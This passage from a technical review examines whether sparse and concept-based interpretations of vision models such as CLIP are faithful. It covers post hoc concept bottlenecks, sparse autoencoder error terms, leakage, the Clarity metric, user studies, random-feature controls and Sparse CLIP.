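The hybrid is a dense probe, meaning a linear classifier on the dense embedding. Setting $R = V - WS$ makes it identical to any dense probe with weights $V$, even if the concept vectors are random or their names are shuffled.

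On CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original model" in the table is a dense linear probe. The hybrid could therefore have reproduced it exactly, so any remaining gap must come from the fitting. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the residual for only ten epochs and penalized large weights, which may explain the two-point gap on CIFAR-100. We can't learn anything about the concepts from the gap or from its small size.

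### The reproduction study

In *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues tested three claims from the 2022 paper: that the models don't compromise the original model's performance, that they need no labelled concept data, and that users can edit them to correct their behaviour. They published the study in 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They reran the classification experiments with the original settings, repeated the editing experiments and the user study, and wrote code that the original release lacked.

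They report that the first two claims generally held and the third did not. Their performance result is good evidence that the original accuracies weren't a fluke. It supports the performance claim for the hybrid but not for the concepts alone, which had an 18-point loss.

The method was also tested on sound with AudioCLIP, an audio version of CLIP. On UrbanSound8K, a collection of city noises, concepts from text reached 55.8% accuracy and the hybrid 60.3%, compared with 61.3% for the original model. On ESC-50, another sound collection, the original model reached 67.0%, but the concepts and the hybrid both reached only 28.0%. If the original classifier was a linear probe on the same embeddings, the residual could have matched it, so something probably went wrong in the fitting. Training can fail to find a solution without loss even though a hybrid guarantees that one exists.

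### Adding the error back to an autoencoder

With an SAE, no fitting is necessary. Researchers usually call its remainder, $r = z - \hat z$, the error term. Adding it back to the reconstruction $\hat z = Da + b$ gives

$$\hat z + r = \hat z + (z - \hat z) = z$$

The model then uses exactly the same vector as before, so its predictions don't change and it loses no accuracy on any task.

This result doesn't depend on the dictionary $D$. If every feature is switched off, then $\hat z = b$ and $r = z - b$, so $\hat z + r$ is still $z$. The same is true of an SAE trained on a different model. The absence of any loss in performance is therefore not evidence that the features are good.

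In the two-dimensional example from the first section, "dog" alone favours class B by 0.216, while the remainder favours class A by 0.306. A hybrid would therefore correctly answer A, but the only concept it could show the reader is "dog", which favours B.

The error term is still useful in experiments. If a researcher changes the code from $a$ to $a'$ and keeps the remainder, the new embedding is

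$$z' = z + D(a' - a)$$

The embedding changes only along the chosen features, so the researcher can measure their effect without also measuring the SAE's reconstruction error. This works well for finding out what one feature does, but it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour all the features together account for.

### What to report instead of the cost

A more informative figure is the share of the hybrid's correct predictions that the concepts also get right alone:

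$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{images that both the hybrid and the concepts alone get right}}{\text{images that the hybrid gets right}}$$

Published accuracies only give limits for this share. On CIFAR-100, the hybrid classifies 68.0% of the images correctly, and the 170 concepts alone classify 52.0% correctly. The share is at most 52.0/68.0, or 76%, which requires that adding the residual never makes a correct answer wrong. It could be as low as 29%, since both might be correct on only 20% of all images.

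The same upper limit is easy to work out for the methods in the previous sections, by imagining that a user adds the remainder back:

| Hybrid | Concepts per image | Accuracy of hybrid | Concepts alone | Share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpLiCE plus remainder, ImageNet | not reported | 61.9 | 42.9 | 69% |
| Labelled concepts plus residual, CIFAR-100 | 170 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 76% |
| Text concepts plus residual, CIFAR-100 | 527 | 69.1 | 60.0 | 87% |
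| Labelled concepts plus residual, CIFAR-10 | 170 | 87.1 | 77.7 | 89% |
| Prisma SAE plus remainder, ImageNet | about 900 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 98% |

SpLiCE and the Prisma SAE would lose no accuracy as hybrids, although their concepts account for very different shares of the correct predictions. The tasks and models differ, so the table does not rank the methods. Having few classes also inflates the shares. With two equally common classes, random predictions from the concept path would match about half of the hybrid's correct answers.

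Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the predictions of their concept-only and hybrid models. They found that the hybrid usually agrees with the concept-only model when the concept-only model is confident, and changes the answer mostly when the concept-only model is unsure and likely to be wrong. This is reassuring and easy to believe, but they also write that *all* of the changed predictions corrected mistakes, which is harder to accept. It would be remarkable for a linear correction to raise accuracy from 52% to 68% on a hundred classes without ever making a correct answer wrong or replacing one wrong answer with another.

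Second, a study should report the effect of deleting the remainder, including how many predictions change and in which classes. For the 2022 models, this means removing the residual predictor. This is a clean test because the concept classifier was fitted without it. If the two had been trained together, the residual predictor might have learned most of what the concept classifier could have learned, and the concept classifier's accuracy without the residual predictor would understate what the concepts could do.

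Deleting an SAE's remainder inside a network is a rougher test, because later layers then receive vectors unlike those they received in training, and this may cause some of the drop in accuracy. To check, a researcher could replace the remainder with one from another image. If the prediction often switches to that image's class, the remainder carries information about the class.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) makes a similar comparison for models that learn a second path, or sidechannel, around the bottleneck. Its Sidechannel Independence Score compares predictions made with and without the sidechannel. The paper also adds a term to the training loss that penalizes reliance on the sidechannel, so the balance between accuracy and interpretability can be adjusted.

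A high share still doesn't show that the concepts match their names. On CIFAR-100, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that several kinds of post hoc bottleneck did only marginally better than the same number of random vectors.

### What a hybrid is good for

A partial explanation can be enough for many images. The hybrid's output is a sum, so a program can check for each image whether the concepts alone would have chosen the same class. If so, those concepts are sufficient for the answer. Otherwise, the system can withhold the explanation or send the image to a person. A doctor might well prefer this to a fully readable classifier that makes more mistakes, as long as the system marks the images where the concepts alone aren't sufficient.

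The objection to leaving dense information in place is that the model's decision may depend on the part nobody can interpret. This matters most for editing and auditing, where a user wants to rule something out. Suppose a model has learned to recognise tables partly by the dogs beside them. An auditor who finds a large weight on "dog" for the class "table" has found a real problem, but a weight of zero doesn't show that the model ignores dogs, because the residual predictor may still respond to them.

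Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested editing in ten such scenarios. In one, every training image of a table also showed a dog, and the test images showed a cat instead. They set the weight of the misleading concept to zero and enlarged the remaining weights to compensate. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 65.6% to 75.0% for the concept-only model, and from 65.7% to 71.3% for the hybrid. They suggest the residual still contained information about the misleading concept.

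That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference in gains is about 3.5 points, and its standard error, estimated from the results for the individual scenarios, is nearly two points. The hybrid gained more in three of the ten scenarios. In the user study, where 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove, the hybrid gained almost as much as the concept-only model (9.4 points versus 9.9).

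Midavaine and colleagues could not reproduce even the concept-only gains. In their scenarios, removing the misleading concept changed accuracy from 86.37% to 86.39%. In their user study, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.3% after the volunteers' edits, and to 74.1% when concepts were removed at random.

The reproduction's unedited models were about 20 points more accurate than the original ones, so they may have relied less on the misleading concepts and had less to correct. The reproduced accuracies may instead be averages over all five classes, as their higher values might suggest, while the original figures cover only the affected class. Averaging would shrink any gain to a fifth, but five times the reproduced gain of 0.02 points is still only 0.1 points. The reproduction's code repository, *Reproducing Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, gives instructions for running six scenarios with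 one random seed, so chance may also have contributed to the difference. Until someone explains the difference, easy editing is a weak argument for accepting a hybrid.

### Using sparse features only during training

A more recent method uses sparse features during training but not when the model makes predictions. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) use this method to fine-tune CLIP, which means training it further on a particular task. Fine-tuning on ImageNet raises accuracy on ImageNet but often makes the model worse on unusual images such as sketches.

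Their method, SAE-FT, starts with an SAE trained on the embeddings of the original CLIP. For ViT-B/16, a mid-sized image encoder, the dictionary has 2,048 features, of which 16 are active for each image. The SAE then stays fixed while CLIP changes. For each training image, let $\Delta z$ be the difference between the new embedding and the original one, and $\Delta a$ the difference between their sparse codes. The first penalty is

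$$\lVert \Delta z - D\,\Delta a \rVert^2$$

The first penalty is small when the dictionary can account for the change in the embedding. The second applies to features that are active now but were inactive for the same image in the original model. Together, the penalties push CLIP to reweight the features it already used instead of adding new ones.

| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | Average of four shifted versions | Average of four other datasets | Overlap of active features with original CLIP |
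|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 86.7 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 83.1 | 0.19 |
| Penalty on the size of $\Delta z$ | 82.8 | 64.5 | 87.8 | 0.67 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 87.8 | 0.78 |

The shifted versions include sketches, artistic renditions and deliberately difficult photographs. SAE-FT clearly beats ordinary fine-tuning on all of these tests. But the method in the third row of the table, which penalizes the squared length of the change and uses no sparse features, does practically as well. The differences of 0.1 point are no larger than the variation between training runs, and Morelli and colleagues call the gains over this simpler penalty marginal.

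SAE-FT's largest advantage over the simpler penalty is on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs. On shifted test images, SAE-FT has an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 38.1, averaged over classes, compared with 34.7 for the simpler penalty. SAE-FT's score varies by 1.6 points between runs, so this advantage is promising but uncertain.

SAE-FT is also sensitive to the number of active features. With 32 instead of 16, accuracy on artistic renditions falls from 78.5% to 72.0%, close to the 71.3% from ordinary fine-tuning. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty strengths for this test, so better settings might recover some of the loss.

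The fine-tuned model reaches its 82.9% accuracy by classifying with its dense embedding, without using the SAE. Morelli and colleagues don't report accuracy for the reconstructions from 16 features, which leave 22% of the variance unexplained in the original CLIP and 25% after SAE-FT.

The SAE makes it easier to see what fine-tuning changed. In one example, the original CLIP misclassifies a pirate ship as a schooner, and its strongest feature responds to schooners. After SAE-FT, the strongest feature responds to pirate ships, and the schooner feature is still active but weaker. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same SAE is no longer usable, because its reconstructions are worse than always predicting the average embedding. The simpler penalty also keeps the SAE usable, with 23% of the variance unexplained. A developer could therefore get nearly the same accuracy and a similar view of the changes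 without using sparse features in training.

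## Does unchanged accuracy show that the representation is interpretable?

The claim that a sparse code has no downside requires that it perform as well as the dense embedding and that people can read it correctly. The previous sections mostly covered performance. Good performance doesn't guarantee that people read the code correctly, because a classifier only needs numbers that differ between classes and works equally well if the names attached to those numbers are wrong.

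### Leakage

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to distinguish crows from ravens using a single concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so a perfect concept score would be 1 for every image, and the model could do no better than chance. But if the score also depends slightly on beak size, crows might get about 0.92 and ravens about 0.97. The classifier can then use a threshold of 0.95 and get most images right. Its explanation for every bird is still "black wings", although it distinguishes them by beak size.

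This is leakage, where concept scores carry information about the task that their names don't describe. Leakage can also involve false concepts. If the model switches on "red bill" for ravens and never for crows, the classifier can use it to recognise ravens, although ravens don't have red bills. Someone comparing the active concepts with the photograph would notice the false red bill, but not the extra information in the wing score.

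Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues gave an early account of leakage in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez then proposed a hybrid model in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). According to *Clarity* (Panousis and Marcos, 2026), it adds a second path around the bottleneck so that the concept scores no longer have to carry the missing information.

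Leakage is most likely when a classifier is trained on the concept scores, because it can learn to use any difference in them that improves its predictions. Zero-shot classification with SpLiCE is less prone to leakage because the class texts determine how much each word counts. A probe trained on SpLiCE's word weights can instead learn how much to count each word.

### Flexibility and precision

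Panousis and Marcos define flexibility as a model's ability to improve its predictions by departing from what its concepts mean. They measure it on two datasets in which annotators marked the concepts present in each image. CUB has 200 bird species and 312 attributes, such as "wing color black". Their version of SUN has 700 kinds of scene and 102 attributes.

Their models use CLIP's image embedding to score each attribute, either by its similarity to the attribute's name, as CLIP does for classes, or with a linear predictor trained on the annotators' labels. A separate learned component uses the same embedding to switch each attribute on or off, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the scores of the attributes that are on. The switching component is trained only on the class labels, with a penalty that keeps most attributes off.

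For one image, let $z_m$ be 1 if concept $m$ is on, let $g_m$ be 1 if the annotators marked it as present, and let $M$ be the number of concepts. Then

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m z_m \qquad\qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\sum_m z_m g_m}{\sum_m z_m}$$

Precision is the share of active concepts that are present in the image. An image with no active concepts gets a precision of zero. Both measures are averages over all images.

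Annotators marked 34 of the 312 attributes for a photograph of a cactus wren. One model switched on 12 attributes, of which 6 were correct, giving a sparsity of 0.96 and a precision of 0.50. Another switched on 27, of which 2 were correct, giving a sparsity of 0.91 and a precision of 0.07. A random draw of 27 attributes would have included about three correct ones.

These results are for ViT-L/14. The ℓ1 penalty acts on the total value of the switches, the ℓ0 penalty acts on an approximate count of them, and the Bernoulli penalty treats each switch as a random event with a low prior probability. The number of active concepts is calculated from the published sparsity.

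| Dataset | Attribute scores | Penalty | Active concepts | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | CLIP similarity | ℓ1 | about 8 | 68.8 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| | | ℓ0 | about 51 | 83.2 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| | | Bernoulli | about 14 | 76.4 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| | Trained predictor | ℓ1 | about 18 | 77.3 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| | | ℓ0 | about 49 | 80.0 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| | | Bernoulli | about 11 | 77.5 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
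| SUN | CLIP similarity | ℓ1 | about 21 | 60.2 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| | | ℓ0 | about 45 | 65.1 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| | | Bernoulli | about 29 | 62.0 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| | Trained predictor | ℓ1 | about 18 | 57.3 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| | | ℓ0 | about 20 | 59.7 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| | | Bernoulli | about 13 | 56.4 | 0.35 | 0.51 |

The two Bernoulli models on CUB have almost the same accuracy and number of active concepts, but more than half of those concepts are correct in one model and fewer than a fifth in the other. On SUN, the ℓ1 model with CLIP similarities and the ℓ0 model with trained scores both reach about 60% accuracy with about 20 active concepts, but their precisions are 0.15 and 0.27. On both datasets, the most accurate model has the lowest precision.

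The published figures also imply that about 10% of the attributes apply to a typical CUB image and about 7% to a typical SUN image, so attributes chosen at random would have those precisions. On CUB, the models that use CLIP similarities are therefore less than twice as precise as random choice, yet they classify 200 species with up to 83% accuracy. CLIP evidently has trouble with these attributes. When Panousis and Marcos tested how well its similarities rank present attributes above absent ones, it scored 0.57 on CUB and 0.73 on SUN, where 0.5 is chance.

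Researchers often report binary accuracy instead, which is the share of concepts that the model correctly marks as on or off, according to the annotations. The best model in the table scores 90.2% on CUB by this measure, while a model that never switched on any concept would score about 90%.

The trained predictor has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from the same kind of annotations used to measure its precision. If the annotators missed a pale eye ring, a predictor trained on their labels will tend to miss it too, while CLIP loses precision for detecting it. Panousis and Marcos acknowledge that the presence of a concept is often open to interpretation. This advantage could explain part of the gap, but probably not a precision close to chance.

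Flexibility is easier to see when the concept scores stay fixed and only the selection changes. On CUB, an ordinary bottleneck that keeps every attribute with a predicted score above 0.7 has about 10 active concepts per image, a precision of 0.77 and an accuracy of 46.9%. The Bernoulli model has about 11 active concepts, a precision of 0.54 and an accuracy of 77.5%. Learning which concepts to switch on therefore raises accuracy by 31 points but lowers precision by 23 points.

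Some of the gain may be legitimate, since it makes sense to mention a wren's striped back and leave out that it has two wings. But the switches depend directly on the dense embedding, so the pattern of active concepts can itself indicate the species, whatever the concepts mean. To separate these explanations, one could switch off every concept that the annotators marked as absent and measure how much accuracy remains.

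Panousis and Marcos also tested three existing kinds of bottleneck, replacing their usual concepts with the CUB attributes. The post hoc bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues had an accuracy of 55.5% and a precision of 0.11, almost the same precision as a random choice. Changing its penalty settings hardly affected the precision. Label-free bottlenecks, which normally take their concepts from a language model, had an accuracy of 70.1% and a precision of 0.17.

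This comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, as Panousis and Marcos partly concede, because they were designed for much larger concept lists. The comparison also counts a concept as active if it strongly raises or lowers the predicted class's score. If a model correctly treats a low score for "red bill" as evidence for a crow, that can count as an error, because the crow has no red bill.

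### Combining the three numbers

Panousis and Marcos argue that a bottleneck has to be sparse, precise and accurate at the same time, and that strength in one respect can't make up for failure in another. Their measure, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{sparsity}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{precision}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{accuracy}}}$$

Clarity is a harmonic mean, so it depends most on its smallest term. The most accurate CUB model in the table has a sparsity of 0.84, a precision of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.83. Raising its accuracy to 1.00 would increase its Clarity by less than 0.01.

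Clarity helps expose models that reach high accuracy with wrong concepts, but its sparsity term doesn't work well for large dictionaries. With SpLiCE's 15,000 words, 30 active concepts give a sparsity of 0.998 and 300 give 0.980. At the precision and accuracy of the best CUB model, using ten times as many concepts would change Clarity by only 0.003. The sparsity percentages reported for Matryoshka autoencoders have the same weakness.

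The less flexible model also doesn't always score higher on Clarity. The ordinary bottleneck with 10 active concepts scores 0.58 and the Bernoulli model 0.72, because the Bernoulli model's gain in accuracy outweighs its loss of precision. Which model is better depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know why the model predicted a species might prefer the ordinary bottleneck, whose concepts are right three times out of four.

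Precision, and therefore Clarity, does not detect the kind of leakage in the crow example. "Black wings" was correct for both birds, so precision would be perfect even though the score carried information about the beak. Clarity also requires every image to be annotated for each concept, and there are no such annotations for most of SpLiCE's 15,000 words or for an autoencoder's unnamed features.

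Dreyer and colleagues use "clarity" for a different measure, which *Sparse CLIP* reports for its features. It scores how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. The measure requires no annotations, but it also doesn't take the feature's name into account, so a feature that responds only to ducks would score highly even if it were labeled "sparrow".

### Trust is not the same as understanding

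To test whether Clarity matches human judgement, Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people through the online platform Prolific, without requiring any knowledge of birds. Each participant judged 30 of the 800 combinations of 100 CUB images and eight models. Participants saw the active concepts and how much each one supported or opposed the model's answer, then rated how likely the answer was to be right, from −2 ("almost sure it's WRONG") to 2 ("almost sure it's RIGHT"). A model's trust score is its average rating.

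| Measure | Correlation with trust across the eight models |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the three terms | 0.97 |
| Precision alone | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic mean of the three terms | 0.91 |
| Sparsity alone | 0.63 |
| Accuracy alone | −0.47 |

People clearly trusted models with correct concepts more. But the study can't show that Clarity predicts trust better than precision does, because each correlation is based on only eight models. The 95% interval for precision's correlation with trust is about 0.70 to 0.99, which easily includes Clarity's value. The models also fall into two groups. Those with a trained predictor had an average trust score of 0.79, and those with CLIP similarities averaged −0.03, so any measure that separates the two groups will correlate strongly with trust.

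The negative correlation with accuracy is too uncertain to count as a finding (p = 0.24), but it raises a question about what the study measured. Trust scores are high when people believe the model, even if it is wrong. Panousis and Marcos suggest that explanations with low Clarity leave users unable to judge whether a model is correct. Testing that would require counting how often participants' judgements were right, which can't be determined from the trust scores.

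### What SpLiCE's users preferred

Bhalla and colleagues ran a user study comparing SpLiCE with label-free bottlenecks and with IP-OMP, which breaks CLIP embeddings down into concepts chosen for the task and allows negative weights. Participants saw 20 randomly chosen ImageNet images that the models had classified correctly, each with the six most important concepts from two of these methods. They rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on how relevant they were to the image, how relevant they were to the model's prediction and how informative they were.

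Users significantly preferred SpLiCE for relevance to the image and for informativeness, at a threshold of p = 0.01. According to the chart's caption, SpLiCE also did better on relevance to the prediction, but the text claims no significant difference there. The description doesn't give the number of participants, so it's hard to tell how precise the ratings are.

The result is good evidence that people find SpLiCE's words sensible and that the words describe the pictures well. But participants saw only the image and the words, not how the model reached its answer. They would probably also have liked six good keywords written for each picture by someone who hadn't consulted CLIP. Their preference therefore can't establish that the words faithfully explain the model's answer.

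Using only correctly classified images makes this problem worse, because a list that fits the picture then also fits the prediction. If CLIP mistakes a retriever for a poodle, a faithful list should contain whatever led to "poodle", and users comparing it with the photograph may well rate it lower for that reason.

Bhalla and colleagues also measure relevance automatically by comparing the active words with the words in human captions. This can detect a concept that isn't in the picture, but it can't show whether the concept influenced a decision. The measure also uses CLIP's own text embeddings to calculate the distance between words, so any errors in how CLIP represents their meaning affect the result.

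Their test on CelebA is better evidence about faithfulness because it changes the code. They set the weights of "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero and classified the images again. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.69 for whether a person wears glasses, but only from 0.97 to 0.96 for gender. With a probe on the codes, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.59 for glasses and from 0.89 to 0.85 for gender. The two words evidently carry much of the information about glasses, as their names suggest. If half of the people in the test images wore glasses, guessing would score 0.5, and the accuracy above that would mean that other words also carried some of this information.

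### Do learned features match human concepts?

The features of a sparse autoencoder come without names and may not correspond to anything a person would recognise. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* compares them with the concept directions of a bottleneck model trained on human-chosen concepts. Each set of directions defines a cone, which contains every vector that can be built by adding them with non-negative weights. If the autoencoder has learned the human-chosen concepts, their directions should lie in or near its cone, and a few of its features should be enough to rebuild each one.

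The paper uses four measures. Coverage is the share of the human directions' squared length that sparse positive combinations of the atoms can rebuild. R² measures how well a linear formula predicts the human concept scores from all the feature activations together. For F1, the paper assigns each feature to the human concept it correlates with most, then checks whether an image's 20 most active features are assigned to its 20 most active human concepts. Alignment is the average correlation between a feature and its best-matching human concept, in direction and in activation.

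As a control, the paper runs the same comparison with an untrained autoencoder, whose weights are random. These are the results on ImageNet, with the trained value first and the random one second:

| Network | R² | F1 | Alignment | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.71 / 0.32 | 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.17 / 0.87 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.76 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.05 | 0.34 / 0.13 | 0.01 / 0.91 |
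| DINOv2 | 0.77 / 0.27 | 0.15 / 0.05 | 0.35 / 0.16 | 0.01 / 0.87 |

The trained autoencoder does clearly better than the random one on R², F1 and alignment. The random autoencoder has higher coverage because its atoms point in all directions, so their positive combinations reach most of the space. The paper concludes that high coverage alone does not show that features are meaningful.

Together, the trained features contain most of the information in the human concepts (measured by R²), but single features rarely stand for single concepts (measured by F1). This gap matters most for a reader, because someone who looks at an image's most active features will usually not find the concepts that a person would have listed.

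The advantage of training is smaller on CUB. R² is 0.81–0.96 for trained autoencoders and 0.71–0.85 for random ones, so a formula can recover most of the bird attributes even from random features. On ViT-B/16, trained and random features have the same alignment to two decimals (0.09).

Using fewer active features doesn't solve the problem. In the paper, allowing more active features improved R², coverage and F1, but the atoms aligned less closely with the directions of individual human concepts. None of these networks is CLIP, and the human concepts are only a partial reference. Their directions come from a bottleneck trained jointly on concepts and classes, which may itself be subject to leakage.

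In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) used a reference that doesn't depend on another trained model. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings in which a corgi is a dog and a dog is an animal. For each feature, they listed the classes that activate it, found the smallest WordNet category containing them all, and calculated what share of that category's classes activate the feature. A feature that activates for every whale class and no others scores 1.

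Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 autoencoder features scored above 0.99, compared with 6 from the same number of random vectors and none of the network's own coordinates. Some of the autoencoder features respond to whole groups, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. This is strong evidence that training produces features that match human categories which random directions do not.

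The 479 are only about one in a thousand of the 491,520 features, however, and a feature that responds to a single class automatically scores 1. The test is also strict. A sensible feature for stripes would fail it, because WordNet has no category made up of just zebras, tigers and deckchairs.

High accuracy does not show that a person can name the features in a sparse code. A linear classifier trained on the sparse codes of DINOv2's final layer reached 83.8% on ImageNet, compared with 83.2% for the dense embedding. For CLIP, the codes reached 81.9% and the dense embedding 79.7%. Olson and colleagues say that more tuning might have raised the dense results, but the codes evidently contain enough information to classify well.

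### Random features as a control

The most critical test of autoencoder features so far comes from research on language models. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data generated from 3,200 known features. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of these features. They then trained autoencoders with 3,200 atoms and a target of 20 active at a time, to match the data.

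When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Top-k selection recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three designs recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common. A good reconstruction can therefore come from the wrong features. This is another reason to worry about rare categories, such as a particular orchid, in vision-language models, although the artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike those in photographs.

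They then compared trained autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, with partly random versions. One fixes its atoms at random directions and learns only when to use them. Another fixes the encoder's weights at random and learns the atoms and the activation thresholds. A "soft-frozen" version learns its atoms but keeps each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

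| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen atoms | Random atoms | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Editing facts | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |
| Detecting a concept with one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The number of active features varies somewhat between these tests but is always at least 160. In another test, one language model described each feature, and a second used the description to predict which texts would activate it. The second model's predictions were correct 90% of the time for trained features and 88% for soft-frozen ones.

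Korznikov and colleagues reasonably conclude that current metrics are not enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features, and they stress that they are criticizing the metrics rather than autoencoders. But the soft-frozen version, which comes closest to full training, is less random than its name suggests, because its atoms can still learn a good deal. An atom that starts at right angles to a concept can turn until its cosine similarity with that concept is 0.6 and still have the required similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$.

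The versions with truly random parts do clearly worse at reconstruction and at editing facts. They come close to the fully trained versions mainly on tests that look for one feature that detects a given concept. Among 73,728 features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A paper that illustrates its method with a few well-chosen features may also be showing chance correlations, so tests of interpretability should include random controls. Tests of accuracy should too, because classifiers can do well on random concepts.

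*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses artificial data with controls at both ends of the scale. The low-end controls are autoencoders with random weights and one with shuffled atoms, and the high-end control is an oracle built from the true features. The shuffled autoencoder is useful because shuffling the atoms leaves the codes unchanged, so any benchmark that uses only the codes, as a probe does, will give it the same score as the intact autoencoder.

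### Must useful features have human names?

One can object that a feature doesn't need to match a predefined label if the aim is to control a model or discover something about it. *Concept Cones* similarly treats human concepts as a partial check and expects autoencoders to find others as well. A feature that matches no attribute in CUB might reflect a real difference between two species that the annotators never considered.

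The objection is right about discovery, as long as someone checks the result against the images. SpLiCE's codes linked monarch butterflies in ImageNet with "lilac flowers", and when Bhalla and colleagues looked at the validation images, nearly half showed purple flowers. The codes also linked the class "woman" in CIFAR-100 with "swimwear" and "bra", and at least 70 of its 600 images showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed. Nobody had labelled the images for flowers or clothing. In both cases the evidence comes from manual inspection, which the codes helped to direct.

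A test of control changes a feature and checks whether the output changes as intended while the rest of it stays the same. The CelebA experiment tested this, and Olson and colleagues report that autoencoder features can steer the images produced by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Such results also need a random baseline. In the fact-editing test by Korznikov and colleagues, random atoms scored roughly 80% as high as trained ones, so successful control is only partly due to the features that training found.

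Neither use is evidence that a person can read a sparse code correctly. A feature that reliably adds a beard to a generated portrait is useful even if its name is wrong. But a doctor who sees "irregular border" in the explanation of a skin diagnosis relies on the name. If the feature actually responds to the ruler that dermatologists place beside suspicious moles, the explanation will mislead her even if the diagnosis is correct.

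## Does training for sparsity remove the cost?

Post hoc methods lose accuracy when they drop the remainder, but a natively sparse model has no remainder, so it could perform as well as a dense model trained on the same data, or even better.

### Two changes to CLIP

The most direct test so far is *Sparse CLIP*, which researchers from Meta and the University of Oxford presented at ICLR 2026. In ViT-L/14, the last layer of each encoder normally produces 768 numbers. The researchers widened this layer by a factor of 72, to 55,296, and put a ReLU after it, as in a standard sparse autoencoder. They kept CLIP's ordinary contrastive loss and did not add a sparsity penalty or a decoder.

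Zero-shot classification works as before, except that it now compares sparse codes. If $a$ is the code of an image and $b$ the code of a class text, the score of the class is

$$\frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

No term in the sum is negative, so a reader can split the score into contributions from the features that the image and the text share. These contributions add up to the whole score, with no separate term for an image average. The codes are therefore a faithful account of the model's predictions, as long as the reader knows what the features mean.

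### Why a ReLU makes the codes sparse

The contrastive loss rewards low similarity between an image and the wrong texts. Dense vectors can achieve this when positive and negative terms cancel. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a dot product of zero although neither contains a zero. Vectors without negative numbers can only have a dot product of zero if no coordinate is nonzero in both. The model therefore lowers its loss by setting the features that an image lacks to zero.

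The ReLU also gives the coordinates a meaning, because it rules out most rotations of the embeddings. Rotating a sparse, non-negative code would usually make some coordinates negative.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, connect this to non-negative matrix factorisation, an older technique that approximates a table of non-negative numbers by the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Imagine a table $A$ with a row for every possible image and a column for every possible text. Each entry is the probability of that pair, divided by the square root of the image's probability times the text's. For one version of the contrastive loss, called spectral, training the two encoders is equivalent to minimising

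$$\lVert A - F_V F_L^\top \rVert^2 \quad \text{with } F_V \ge 0,\; F_L \ge 0$$

where the rows of $F_V$ and $F_L$ are the image and text codes, scaled by the square roots of their probabilities.

Wang and colleagues then work out what an ideal solution looks like. They assume that every matching pair comes from a hidden category, such as a breed of dog, and that the two members of the pair are otherwise unrelated. One optimal code then has a coordinate for each category $c$, with the value

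$$\frac{P(c \mid x)}{\sqrt{P(c)}}$$

for an input $x$. An image that clearly belongs to one category has one active feature. For pairs of images, they also prove that this solution is the only one, apart from the order of the coordinates, if each category has at least one example that belongs to no other.

This explains why sparsity appears, but it doesn't guarantee that CLIP will learn readable features. CLIP uses a different contrastive loss and rescales its vectors, and Wang and colleagues extend the equivalence to images and texts only in theory. Their experiments use small image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a probe on the non-negative features, about 70% of which were zero, reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 85.4% for dense features from the same layer. But a probe on the dense model's features before that layer did best, at 88.0%.

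### Controlling the number of active features

*Sparse CLIP* bases its design on experiments with small models trained on 15 million image-text pairs. Adding a ReLU without widening the layer lowered ImageNet accuracy. Widening the layer without a ReLU left every feature active and did not improve accuracy. When the layer had a ReLU, accuracy rose as it was widened, while the number of active features levelled off.

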